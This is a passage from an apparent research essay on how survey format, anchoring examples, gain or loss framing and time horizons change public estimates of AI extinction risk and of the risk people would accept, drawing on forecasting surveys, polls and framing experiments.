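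The graduates first answered in percentages. The institute later returned to the same sample with a list of ten events and their probabilities, including a fair coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 by filling in the X in "1-in-X", and did the same for other risks.

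| Who answered, and in what form | Median, extinction by 2100 | Median, extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts, percentage | 6% | 3% |
| College graduates, percentage | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, "1 in X" with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The graduates' first median was 750,000 times their second for extinction from any cause, and 600,000 times their second for extinction caused by AI. With a world population of 8 billion, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a one-in-30-million chance amounts to about 270. Spread over the rest of the century, those 270 deaths come to fewer than four a year, far below the toll from commercial flying. A government that took its risk estimate from these graduates could justify enormous spending on AI safety or almost none, depending on which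 median it used.

The ratio between the two risks barely changed. When people answered in percentages, the median for all extinction was 2.5 times the median for AI, and when they answered in odds, it was twice the median for AI. A ratio of medians can hide large changes in individual answers, but this is what coherent arbitrariness would look like in beliefs about extinction. People had a fairly steady view of how AI compares with other dangers but hardly any view of how large the risks are.

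The study can't separate the effect of the "1 in X" scale from that of the examples, because the institute introduced them together. Percentages may have kept answers high, since people who write percentages mostly use whole numbers, and the smallest above zero is 1%. The examples may have pulled answers down by showing respondents unlikely events with chances of one in 300,000 and one in 10 million. Respondents had also answered once before, and some may have taken the repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong.

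One follow-up suggests that the examples did affect people's answers. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that his team later removed the least likely events from the list and found that several respondents were simply choosing the lowest number shown. Karger did not know whether these respondents were badly calibrated or were choosing the lowest number, whatever it was, to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, their answer of one in 30 million would not be a probability estimate.

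A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* proposed two further versions that would largely separate the causes. One would keep the rare events but state them as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%. The other would keep the odds but list only fairly common events, such as a one-in-6 roll of a die and the one-in-100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. If the first version gave a median of 0.01% for extinction from AI, 200 times lower than the original 2%, the examples would account for about 2.3 of the 5.8 orders of magnitude. The other 3.5 would come from the odds scale or from the combination of odds with rare examples.

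Research on how people read probabilities suggests that the scale itself has some effect. People generally see a 5% chance as less risky than a "1 in 20" chance, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). They may also see 10 in 100 as more likely than 1 in 10, an error that *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) describes as a ratio bias. Both findings concern how large a given figure seems to a reader. If "1 in 100" seems more dangerous than 1%, a person will need a bigger X to convey a very small danger, which fits the direction of the institute's result. But this alone seems very unlikely to account for a factor of 600,000.

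This research also doesn't settle which format a survey should use. Frequencies are convenient below 1%, where percentages need several decimal places. But the 2023 review advises against making readers compare "1 in X" figures with different denominators, as the institute's list required its respondents to do. According to *Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond* (2022), it is unclear which format communicates risk best, if any does.

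### Whether examples correct or mislead

The lower figures could be the better ones. Karger believes that most people have little feel for probabilities such as one in 10,000, because everyday events are seldom that rare, and that reference events can help. He tried this on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of about one in 50,000.

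In that case the example raised the estimate, whereas in the extinction survey estimates were much lower when examples were shown. Researchers can check answers about stings against official records, but they can't check answers about extinction. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that his colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on low-probability questions with known answers, and that some methods of asking had produced more accurate forecasts than others among the first few hundred people. The hope is that a method that works for lightning and falling fridges will also work for extinction. It may not, because knowing how rare lightning deaths are helps a respondent estimate the risk from stings but helps very little with the risk from AI.

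The odds format might also shift specialists' forecasts, but as of that interview the institute had not tried it on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity below the announcement, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent in probability. A reader replied that an effect hundreds of times smaller would still matter. If the odds format cut the public's AI figure by a factor of 600,000 and the experts' by a factor of 1,000, the experts' median would fall from 3% to about one in 33,000.

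The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters performed about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. This record doesn't settle whose risk estimates are more accurate, and doing well on near-term questions is weak evidence that someone can tell a 3% risk from a 0.003% one.

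One remedy, suggested in a comment on *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, is to have respondents first choose between ranges such as "1 in 10 to 1 in 100" and "1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000", and then narrow their answer down. This would spare them from writing strings of zeros. But the list of ranges has to end somewhere, and if some people pick the lowest number they see, the designer's choice of where to end it will partly determine the results.

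### Words, ranges and percentages

In two polls by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, Americans appeared to take the risk of extinction from AI more seriously when asked for a percentage than when offered verbal categories. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) describes the first poll, which surveyed 2,444 adults in April 2023 and used categories running upwards from "not at all likely". The second poll, in June 2023, asked 2,407 adults for the percentage likelihood that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the mean answer was 26%. When Rethink Priorities published the June results, it reported that 66% of US adults had called extinction "not at all likely" in the April poll.

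The mean exaggerates the contrast, because a minority of very high answers pulled it up. The median was 15%, the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would answer exactly zero. A journalist could use the same responses to report truthfully that Americans on average see a one-in-four chance of extinction from AI, or that their most common answer is one in a hundred.

The April poll also asked about shorter periods, the next 10 years and the next 50, while the June question ran to 2100, about 77 years away. Rethink Priorities doesn't specify which April question the 66% refers to, but the ten-year question seems more likely given the other April results. For that period, 9% of adults thought extinction at least "moderately likely", which would leave 25% for "slightly likely". For the 50-year period, 22% did, which would leave only 12%.

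If the 66% does refer to ten years, the period could explain much of the difference. With a constant yearly risk, a 15% chance by 2100 equals about 2% over a decade, which a person might well call "not at all likely". Over 50 years it equals 10%, which is harder to describe that way. The two polls therefore can't show how much difference the scale made. Rethink Priorities did expect answers to be "very susceptible" to the question's wording and the answer options.

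Surveys that use the same scale can still get different answers. The median was 2% among the Forecasting Research Institute's graduates and 15% among Rethink Priorities' respondents, although both groups came from Prolific and gave percentages for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Rethink Priorities weighted its results to represent all US adults, not just graduates. Its poll also presented a public statement, signed by prominent AI researchers and executives, that called for extinction risk from AI to be a global priority. The statement may have raised respondents' answers if they read it before giving a percentage.

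Verbal categories hide some of these problems. US intelligence analysts use "very unlikely" for probabilities from 5% to 20%, according to a research summary published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. The survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* labelled that range "unlikely" and used "very unlikely or impossible" for anything under 5%. A respondent who thought the risk was 4% and one who thought it was one in 30 million would have ticked the same box, and the analysis would have counted both as 2.5%.

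People's descriptions of a risk can also seem inconsistent with the numbers they give. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about human extinction from AI and then put the chance at roughly 15%. She would probably have appeared unconcerned on a verbal scale but alarmed on a percentage scale.

Precise numbers carry information when forecasters know their subject. The museum's summary describes a study in which rounding forecasters' numerical estimates to match broad verbal categories made the estimates significantly less accurate. So people can distinguish probabilities more finely than ordinary words allow. But the categories in that comparison were several percentage points wide, so the result doesn't imply that anyone can distinguish one in 100,000 from one in 100 million.

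### Payments for small cuts in the risk of death

Economists have a way of testing whether people's answers respond to differences between tiny probabilities. They ask how much people would pay for a safety measure and vary how much it reduces the risk of death. Standard theory makes a sharp prediction. Let *p* be a person's risk of dying this year, *w* their wealth and *u*(*w*) the value they place on being alive with that wealth, with death counted as zero. The most they should pay, *v*, for a small reduction *d* in the risk leaves them as well off as before:

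(1 − *p* + *d*) · *u*(*w* − *v*) = (1 − *p*) · *u*(*w*)

When *d* and *v* are small, this gives approximately

*v* ≈ *d* · *u*(*w*) / [(1 − *p*) · *u*′(*w*)]

where *u*′(*w*) is the value of an extra dollar. Everything multiplying *d* is fixed for a given person, so a reduction twice as large should be worth almost exactly twice as much. The prediction doesn't depend on how cautious people are or how much they value money. It would fail only if the payments were large enough to make them noticeably poorer.

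In *Willingness to Pay for Health Protection*, Hammitt and Graham (1999) reviewed studies published since 1980 and ran their own telephone surveys. The amounts people said they would pay to reduce a risk generally rose with the size of the reduction, but by much less than theory requires, and in some studies they hardly rose at all.

This is a problem for estimates of the *value of a statistical life*, because they then depend on the size of the risk reduction the researcher chose. The value of a statistical life is the money people give up for small cuts in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. Suppose people say they would pay $500 for a device that cuts their yearly risk of death by one in 10,000. If 10,000 people buy it, they spend $5 million and avoid one expected death. If another group would also pay $500 for a device half as effective, 20,000 people must buy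 it to avoid one expected death, and the value of a statistical life doubles to $10 million.

One reason for such answers may be that small probabilities feel closer together than they are. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* cites work by Zhang and Maloney in which people's estimates of frequencies were distorted in a regular way. If *p* is the true probability and *q* the perceived one, the distortion has roughly the form

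ln[*q* / (1 − *q*)] = *g* · ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] + *c*

where *c* is a constant and *g* is often below 1. With *g* at 0.5, a risk that is really 100 times smaller seems only about ten times smaller. A person who perceived risks this way would pay too little extra for a much bigger reduction, even if they reasoned perfectly from what they perceived.

If poor perception is part of the problem, a visual aid might help. Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001) tested this in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, which asked about 1,100 Americans what they would pay for an airbag that protects against side impacts. Some respondents heard that the airbag would cut their yearly risk of dying in a car by a certain amount, and others that it would cut the risk by twice as much. The researchers also randomly assigned respondents to see no visual aid or one of three: a ladder of familiar risks with equal spacing,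 a ladder on which each step multiplied the risk, or a large array of dots with some of them marked.

Without an aid, respondents didn't offer significantly more for the larger reduction. They did with the multiplying ladder or the dots, and with the dots the amounts they offered came close to the predicted two-to-one ratio. This kind of scope insensitivity therefore comes partly from how a survey presents the risk, and a better survey can reduce it.

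Extinction risks are harder to draw. At 25,000 dots to a sheet, it would take 1,200 sheets to show one marked dot in 30 million. A ladder on which each rung multiplies the risk fits on a page, but its rungs need labels such as lightning strikes and car accidents, so it closely resembles the list of examples that the Forecasting Research Institute showed its graduates. The ladder helps people tell small risks apart, but its labels could also anchor their answers.

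Visual aids also don't establish whether the answers are at the right level. The dots brought the ratio between two payments close to what theory predicts, but Ariely and colleagues' participants also asked for sensibly higher payments for longer noises, even though their starting point depended on an arbitrary number. A tolerance survey could therefore pass a scope test and still produce a limit that is ten times too high or too low.

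### From beliefs and payments to tolerance

None of these experiments measured the highest catastrophic risk people would accept. The wheel of fortune changed estimates of a fact, the odds format changed beliefs about extinction, and the experiments with social security numbers and airbags concerned payments for one's own benefit. Any conclusion about whether stated risk tolerance would change as much is therefore an inference.

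The risk people say they would accept could shift more with the numbers shown and the response scale than their estimates of extinction risk do. To estimate the chance of extinction, people can think about how AI might cause it, and they may have heard an expert's figure. Naming an acceptable chance requires them to weigh benefits, deaths and future generations and turn the result into a probability. They also have more reason to follow hints, since they may suppose that a researcher who offers 1% knows what risk a reasonable society tolerates. The aviation benchmark in the Australian survey could have been such a hint for anyone who knew how rarely aircraft crash.

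It could also move less, because many people may refuse any chance of human extinction on principle, and a starting figure is unlikely to change an answer of zero. Others may stick to a comparison they trust, such as the risk they accept when they drive. If two-fifths of a sample would always answer zero, even a strong anchor could change only the other three-fifths of answers, though the median would be among them.

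A yes-or-no question spares respondents from having to produce a number, but if acceptance hardly depends on the stated risk, small changes in acceptance can greatly change the limit inferred from it. Suppose that 55% of people would accept a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, 50% a 1% risk and 45% a 10% risk. The median limit is 1%, and acceptance falls by only five percentage points each time the risk rises tenfold. With 400 respondents to each question, the margin of error is also about five points. Chance alone could therefore put the apparent limit at 0.1% or at 10%, even if anchors and wording had no effect.

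The scale also matters when someone compares the risk people would accept with the risk they believe exists. Dana, the nurse who puts the risk at 5% and her limit at 1%, might answer one in 15 million and one in 75 million on an odds scale with rare examples. On either scale, she thinks the risk is five times what she would accept. But if her limit came from the odds scale and the risk estimate came from experts who had answered 3%, the risk would appear to be more than two million times her limit. With both figures in percentages, it would be three times her limit. An experiment that asked the same people for their belief and their limit on each scale could show whether the two answers shift together between scales.

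## Experiments on gain and loss wording

The best-known framing experiment is the disease problem in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice*. University students in the United States and Canada imagined that a disease would kill 600 people unless the government acted, and chose between two programmes. One group of 152 read about lives saved, and another of 155 read about deaths.

| Programme | Wording about lives saved | Chose it | Wording about deaths | Chose it |
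|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 200 people live | 72% | 400 people die | 22% |
| Gamble | 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that none do | 28% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 78% |

The two versions describe the same outcomes. Saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die, and a one-in-three chance of saving everybody is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so a person could reasonably choose either, but description invariance requires them to make the same choice in both versions.

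### How prospect theory explains the reversal

The wording can move the reference point from which, in prospect theory, people judge gains and losses. "Saved" suggests a starting point at which all 600 people are dead, so every survivor is a gain. "Die" suggests one at which they are all alive, so every death is a loss. A gamble that gives outcome *x* with probability *p* and outcome *y* with probability *q* has the value

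*V* = π(*p*) · *v*(*x*) + π(*q*) · *v*(*y*)

where *v* measures how good or bad an outcome seems from the reference point, and π converts a probability into the weight it gets in the decision. Each extra life makes less difference as the total grows, so going from no deaths to 100 seems a bigger change than going from 500 to 600.

As a rough illustration, let the value of saving *n* people be √*n*, let the value of losing them be −2√*n* because losses count for more than gains, and let the weights equal the probabilities. Saving 200 people for certain is worth 14.1 and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so the certain programme has the higher value. Losing 400 people for certain is worth −40 and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 is worth −32.7, so the gamble has the higher value.

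This reversal occurs because each further life counts for less than the one before. The extra weight on losses doesn't cause it, because that weight doubles the value of both options in the death version. The weight becomes important when a choice mixes gains with losses, such as accepting a risk of catastrophe for the benefits of AI.

### Replications with thousands of people

Later experiments usually find the same pattern but a smaller effect. The Many Labs project gave the disease problem to 6,344 people. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, reports that the project's estimate was probably 53% to 67% of the original effect.

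In *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021) analysed the choices that 88,181 people in 47 countries made in the disease problem between March and May 2020, when it was much less hypothetical. They found a framing effect of 0.69 on a standard scale called Cohen's *d*, compared with 0.60 in Many Labs. Their sample came from the *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, in which 66% of people who read about lives saved chose the certain programme, compared with 37% of those who read about deaths.

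The participants came from social media, and nearly three-quarters were women, so they don't represent the populations of their countries. But the effect also appears in samples recruited in other ways. *Online panels in social science research* found gaps of 33 percentage points among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 27 points among attentive members of another panel. About a quarter of the Mechanical Turk workers had seen the problem before, but this didn't change the effect. Rachev and colleagues, however, found a smaller effect among people who knew the problem, so familiarity may reduce it a little.

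They also found slightly larger framing effects among people who reported more stress or more concern about the coronavirus. If the same is true of AI, wording could affect poll results slightly more during a week of extinction warnings than in a week without them.

Gaines got a different result with a realistic policy question. In autumn 2020, he asked 1,000 Americans to imagine running pandemic policy for their state, where ending all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week. Respondents chose between two plans for relaxing the rules more gradually, with the same odds as in the original problem. The certain plan was only about five percentage points more popular with the survival wording than with the death wording, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

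Among the 134 respondents who knew someone who had died of Covid, the gap was about 20 points, though with so few people it wasn't statistically significant either. This doesn't fit the possible explanation that people think harder about a decision that resembles the news, which predicts a smaller gap in this group. Gaines also compared his result with 11 other estimates from the pandemic, and most were at least as large as the Many Labs effect. His study shows that the effect can almost vanish in a particular question, so nobody can assume its size in an AI survey without testing it.

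### From 600 lives to humanity

In the square-root illustration, multiplying every number of lives by *k* multiplies every value by √*k*, so the preferred programme stays the same. On this version of prospect theory, a threat to 8 billion people should produce the same reversal as a threat to 600.

The effect of wording seems to depend on how many lives are at stake. In *Perceived Social Context and Risk Preference* (1995), Wang and Johnston found the usual reversal of preference between gain and loss wording when 6,000 or 600 lives were at stake. With 60 or six lives, most participants chose the gamble under both wordings. One interpretation is that people treat a small group somewhat like a family, and would rather give everyone a chance than sacrifice some members for certain. In *Framing Effects: Dynamics and Task Domains* (1996), Wang compared lives with money and public property. Risk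 preferences shifted abruptly with group size when lives were at stake, but more gradually with the amount when money or property was at stake.

Humanity's size puts it with the group of 6,000. But the 8 billion include the respondent and the respondent's family and friends, so extinction may feel like a threat to a small group. If it does, most people might gamble on saving everyone whatever the wording. The group-size experiments don't show whether people would respond to extinction as a threat to a large group or a small one.

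An AI version of the disease problem also needs a certain loss to set against the gamble. Suppose a ban on advanced AI means that 50 million people will die of diseases it would have cured, while going ahead cures the diseases but brings a 5% chance that all 8 billion people die. Using the square-root values, the ban wins when the question counts survivors:

- ban, 7.95 billion people certainly live: √7,950,000,000 ≈ 89,200
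- go ahead, 95% chance that 8 billion live: 0.95 × √8,000,000,000 ≈ 85,000

When the question counts deaths, going ahead wins:

- ban, 50 million people certainly die: −2 × √50,000,000 ≈ −14,100
- go ahead, 5% chance that 8 billion die: 0.05 × −2 × √8,000,000,000 ≈ −8,900

The death wording favours going ahead, even though that would cause 400 million deaths on average, eight times as many as the ban. This result could easily change, because people tend to overweight small probabilities. If they gave the 5% chance a weight of 8%, both wordings would favour the ban and the reversal would disappear.

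Some evidence suggests that framing matters less at probabilities near 0% or 100%, which most questions about AI catastrophe involve. *Probabilities and the risky-choice framing effect* (2023) describes an inverted-U pattern, in which the framing effect is smaller for gambles with probabilities such as 1% or 99% than for those with moderate ones. The gap of about 30 points in the pandemic survey came from a gamble with odds of one in three, so it probably overestimates the effect for a question about a 1% risk. *Reference-Point Theory* lists other things that change the effect's size, including the desirability of the victims, how soon the outcomes arrive and whether participants have to give reasons.

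### When a question describes only one option

Many questions about AI risk ask whether a single option is acceptable, rather than asking people to choose between a certain loss and a gamble. The same technology can be described as having "a 95% chance that humanity survives" or "a 5% chance that it does not". Psychologists call this *attribute framing*. According to *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025), people generally rate the option more favourably when it is described positively.

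Death wording could therefore push answers about AI in either direction, depending on what respondents compare the risk with. In a question about a single technology, it draws attention to the danger and should make people less willing to accept the technology. In a choice between AI and a ban that would certainly lead to deaths, it makes the ban look like a sure loss and may make people more willing to accept the risk from AI.

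### Whether the risk is new or already present

The comparison also depends on whether the respondent starts from a world with AI risk, as in the Australian delay question, or one without it, as in the benefits question. Prospect theory predicts that the same person, with the same values, would set different risk limits from these two starting points.

Let *b* be the benefits of AI and *L* the harm of a catastrophe, measured in the same units, and let losses count λ times as much as gains. For simplicity, ignore the curvature of *v* and the weighting of small probabilities. Someone who starts with neither the risk nor the benefits will accept a risk *p* if

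*b* > λ · *p* · *L*

so the highest risk she accepts is *b* / (λ*L*). Someone who starts with both will give up the benefits to remove the risk only if

*p* · *L* > λ · *b*

so she puts up with any risk below λ*b* / *L*. The second limit is λ² times the first.

Dana, the nurse from earlier sections, might think that the benefit of the cures AI could bring is a hundredth as large as the harm of a catastrophe. If losses count twice as much as gains for her, she would accept a new risk of up to 0.5% to get the cures, but would tolerate an existing risk of up to 2% to keep them. An expert estimate of 1% would be above the first limit and below the second.

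A delay falls between these cases because nobody yet has the cures that would arrive late. Tversky and Kahneman write that credit-card companies wanted shops to call the difference between cash and card prices a "cash discount" rather than a "credit-card surcharge", because customers mind paying a surcharge more than missing a discount. Similarly, "ten more years without a cure for cancer" sounds like a loss, while "a cure for cancer ten years later" sounds more like a postponed gain. If Dana treats the delay as a missed gain, she gives it no extra weight and her limit is 1%.

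Economists find a similar gap when they ask about money. *Willingness to pay* is the most someone would pay to get something or avoid a harm, and *willingness to accept* is the least they would take to give it up or put up with the harm. *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 2002) found that willingness to accept was about seven times willingness to pay on average. The ratio was highest for things people don't normally buy, such as environmental goods, and lowest in experiments with money or close substitutes for it.

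If a ratio of seven applied to AI risk, a person who would give up a benefit to remove a 0.7% risk would accept a new risk of only 0.1% to gain the same benefit. The ratio is an average from questions about money, and nobody trades AI risk, so this calculation only illustrates how much it could matter whether people already face the risk.

Some of the gap between what people would pay and what they would accept is also reasonable. People's wealth limits what they can pay to prevent extinction, but they can refuse any sum for allowing it, since money would be useless afterwards. Another reason is that the two questions assume different rights. Asking what people would accept assumes that safety is theirs to give up, while asking what they would pay assumes that they have to buy it. Choosing between the questions is partly a moral decision about who should bear the burden, which a survey can't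 settle.

### Removing a risk and reducing it

People also care whether a measure removes a danger completely. In an unpublished experiment that Tversky and Kahneman cite, participants considered a hypothetical vaccine that cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. They found it more attractive when it was described as fully effective against one of two equally likely strains than when it was described as effective in half of all cases, though the reduction in risk was the same.

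An AI safety measure can be described in the same two ways. If AI-designed pandemics made up half of the catastrophic risk from AI, a measure that stopped all of them could be said to "eliminate the risk of AI-designed pandemics" or "halve the risk of an AI catastrophe". Judging by the vaccine experiment, more people would probably accept a long delay if they read the first description. Cutting the total risk from 5% to 0.5%, as in the Australian question, may also get less support than cutting it from 4.5% to zero, although both remove 4.5 percentage points.

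Splitting a risk into stages can have a similar effect. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, most people preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. Other respondents read that a disease had a 10% chance of being caused by a dangerous virus. If it was, one programme would lose 75 lives for certain and the other would have an 80% chance of losing 100. The overall odds were the same as before, but most of these respondents preferred the risk of losing 100 lives. They seem to have ignored the first stage and judged the options as if the virus were already there.

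AI questions often have this two-stage form, because they are about the danger if companies build superintelligent systems. A respondent who thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance of that happening may still answer as though it were certain. The risk limit she gives would then apply to a world with superintelligence, and a regulator couldn't compare it directly with a forecast of the overall risk this century.

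### How bad extinction seems

The risk a person will accept should also depend on how bad they think the outcome would be, and a few added sentences can change that judgement. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied this with 2,507 people from the British and American public and the University of Oxford. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. They judged whether the first two outcomes or the last two differed more in badness.

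With 8 billion people alive, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion. A person who cares mainly about deaths should find the first difference greater. Someone who cares most about humanity's future should pick the second, because people could recover from a catastrophe that killed 80% but not from extinction. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

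Randomly chosen groups read different descriptions. One described zebras dying instead of people, and another described people becoming sterile instead of dying. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the last, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or depression unless it went extinct.

| What participants read | British public | American public | Oxford students |
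|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebra deaths | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| A long and very happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The percentages cover only people who ranked no catastrophe as best and total extinction as worst. Including the others hardly changes the pattern. With them included, the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad still rises from 19% with deaths only to 39% with the reminder and 67% with the happy future. All the increases in the table were statistically significant except the one for sterility among Americans.

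This experiment measured moral judgement, not risk tolerance. It contained no probabilities, and participants didn't say how much risk they would accept for any benefit. Two people could both find extinction uniquely bad and still accept very different chances of it. Participants also chose which difference was greater without saying by how much, so the results can't be converted into a stricter limit on acceptable risk.

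The change from 23% to 77% is also not a framing effect in the strict sense, because the happy future is new information about what extinction would destroy. The reminder is closer to a framing effect, because it mostly spelled out what participants could have worked out for themselves, that humanity could recover if some people survived but not if everyone died. It still more than doubled the British share. Just mentioning future generations in a tolerance survey could plausibly lower the limit people give.

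Describing the benefits of AI has a less predictable effect. Telling poll respondents that AI will end disease and poverty gives them a better reason to accept a risk, but it also makes the future they could lose more valuable. Dana might therefore raise her limit or lower it.

Wording may have less effect on people with settled views. Schubert and colleagues gave the deaths-only and happy-future versions to 71 people who regarded reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Among those who ranked the outcomes as expected, 86% of the deaths-only group and 95% of the happy-future group found extinction uniquely bad. The difference was not statistically significant, though the groups were small. By contrast, 22% of the 183 Americans in a preliminary study said that human extinction would not be bad. Unless a survey of risk tolerance includes a question about this, their answers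 would look like a high tolerance for risk.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to find out which themes might move them to political action. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The themes concerned different harms, so the test didn't isolate gain or loss wording. It also didn't measure how much risk people would accept. People who would accept almost no risk of extinction might still not be moved to act by a message about it, for example because they find the subject too frightening or too remote.

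### Whether people are wrong to answer differently

Some psychologists argue that respondents to the disease problem haven't contradicted themselves. David Mandel proposed in 2014 that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the certain programme might save more than 200 people in the "saved" version and fewer than 200 in the "die" version, so it makes sense to like it better in the "saved" version.

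Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% chose the certain programme in the survival version and 26% in the death version. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, so the gap halved. But each group had only about 38 people, and the reduction was not statistically significant. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the test with about 98 people per group and still found a strong framing effect. They also report that their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in his classes for years. Among his 250 most recent students, 63% chose the certain programme in the survival version and 25% in the death version.

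Mandel disputed the replication, but the larger samples make it unlikely that the "at least" reading explains most of the effect. McKenzie and colleagues add that this reading isn't plausible for gambles over money, where framing effects also occur.

Another defect of the original problem is that it describes the gamble completely but mentions only the survivors or only the deaths for the certain programme. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested versions that mentioned the survivors, the deaths or both for each option. Some combinations made the effect larger and others reversed it. When both options had complete descriptions, the effect was about half its usual size. Only 97 people in their experiment saw complete descriptions, but *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are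 Matched and Complete* found the effect again with 477.

Both objections are useful to anyone writing a survey about AI. "At least a 95% chance that humanity survives" allows a risk anywhere from zero to 5%, whereas "at least a 5% chance that it does not" allows anything from 5% to certain extinction. A person could consistently accept the first and refuse the second. Asking about "exactly a 5% chance of extinction and a 95% chance of survival" removes this ambiguity and states both outcomes.

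Sher and McKenzie (2006) offer a different defence in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*. They argue that responding differently to two equivalent descriptions is irrational only if the listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. In everyday speech, the choice is often informative. People are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it was full before, and more likely to describe a research team by its successes if the team is strong. So a patient who hears a doctor talk about survival may reasonably infer that the treatment is better than the alternatives.

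This defence fits questions that describe a single option better than it fits the disease problem, where both programmes get the same kind of wording. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established what information this wording would convey in favour of one programme. Questions about acceptable AI risk often describe a single option. Respondents who read about a 95% chance of survival may accept the risk partly because they assume the researchers find this figure reassuring.

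Even if that is reasonable, it makes the answers less useful for policy. Suppose a government that favours rapid AI development asks about survival and finds that 60% of people accept the risk, while a campaign group asks about extinction and finds that 40% do. People in both samples may have sensibly taken a hint from the question. But if the government cited its result as public support for its position, it would be citing answers that its position had helped to produce. In a split-ballot experiment, the hint is false because the researchers chose each person's wording at random.

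McKenzie and colleagues also argue that people's preferences may be incomplete. Someone who values a hat at between $10 and $20, with no exact price in mind, could buy it for $15 one day and refuse that price another day without making a mistake. Dana might similarly reject a 10% risk and accept a 0.01% risk, but be undecided about everything from 0.5% to 2%. If survival wording leads her to say 2% and death wording leads her to say 0.5%, neither answer is a mistake, but a regulator would be wrong to treat either figure as her exact limit.

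It isn't clear that people want their answers to the two versions of the disease problem to agree. Kahneman and Tversky reported that respondents who saw their conflicting choices still wanted to be consistent, but gave no figures. In experiments by Frisch, cited by McKenzie and colleagues, 31% to 53% of people whose answers changed did not think the two versions called for the same answer. In a newer experiment by McKenzie's group, participants saw both versions one after the other. About 20% showed a framing effect, and the average participant thought it slightly more reasonable than unreasonable to answer differently. Reading arguments for and against consistency hardly changed participants' views.

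These findings weaken the case that respondents are irrational, but setting an AI risk threshold still requires a figure that doesn't depend on how the question is worded. Researchers could reduce the effect of wording by describing both outcomes in full, using exact probabilities and telling respondents that a computer had chosen the wording at random. But in the disease problem, complete descriptions removed only about half of the effect, and people with incomplete preferences may still give different answers however carefully the question is written.

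## Experiments on the time horizon

Every acceptable-risk figure covers some period, even if the question doesn't state one, and the length of that period affects how much danger a given percentage allows.

### How a yearly risk adds up

As already mentioned, a yearly risk that stays at *p* adds up over *T* years to

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ

| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
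|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |

Small annual risks can be added together with little error, so 0.01% a year comes to about 1% over a century. For larger annual risks, the total is less than the sum, because each later year's risk applies only if people have survived the earlier years.

A constant yearly risk is a fair assumption for asteroid strikes, which don't depend on what people invent. It suits AI less well, because much of the danger may come when companies first build systems more capable than people. Suppose this happens in the next ten years, with a total risk of 5% during that decade and none afterwards. The risk is then 5% over ten years, 50 years or 100 years. Someone who assumed the ten-year risk stayed constant would get 40% for the century. If the dangerous decade instead starts 30 years from now,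 the risk is zero over the next ten years and 5% over the next 50.

The formula is also misleading when someone is unsure how large the risk is. Suppose Dana, the nurse from earlier sections, thinks it equally likely that AI carries a 2% risk every year and that it carries none. Her estimate for the first year is 1%, which the formula would convert to 63% over a century. But her estimate for the century is 43%, because she thinks there is an even chance that the danger doesn't exist. Her two estimates are consistent, although they don't fit the formula.

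### Seat belts and floods

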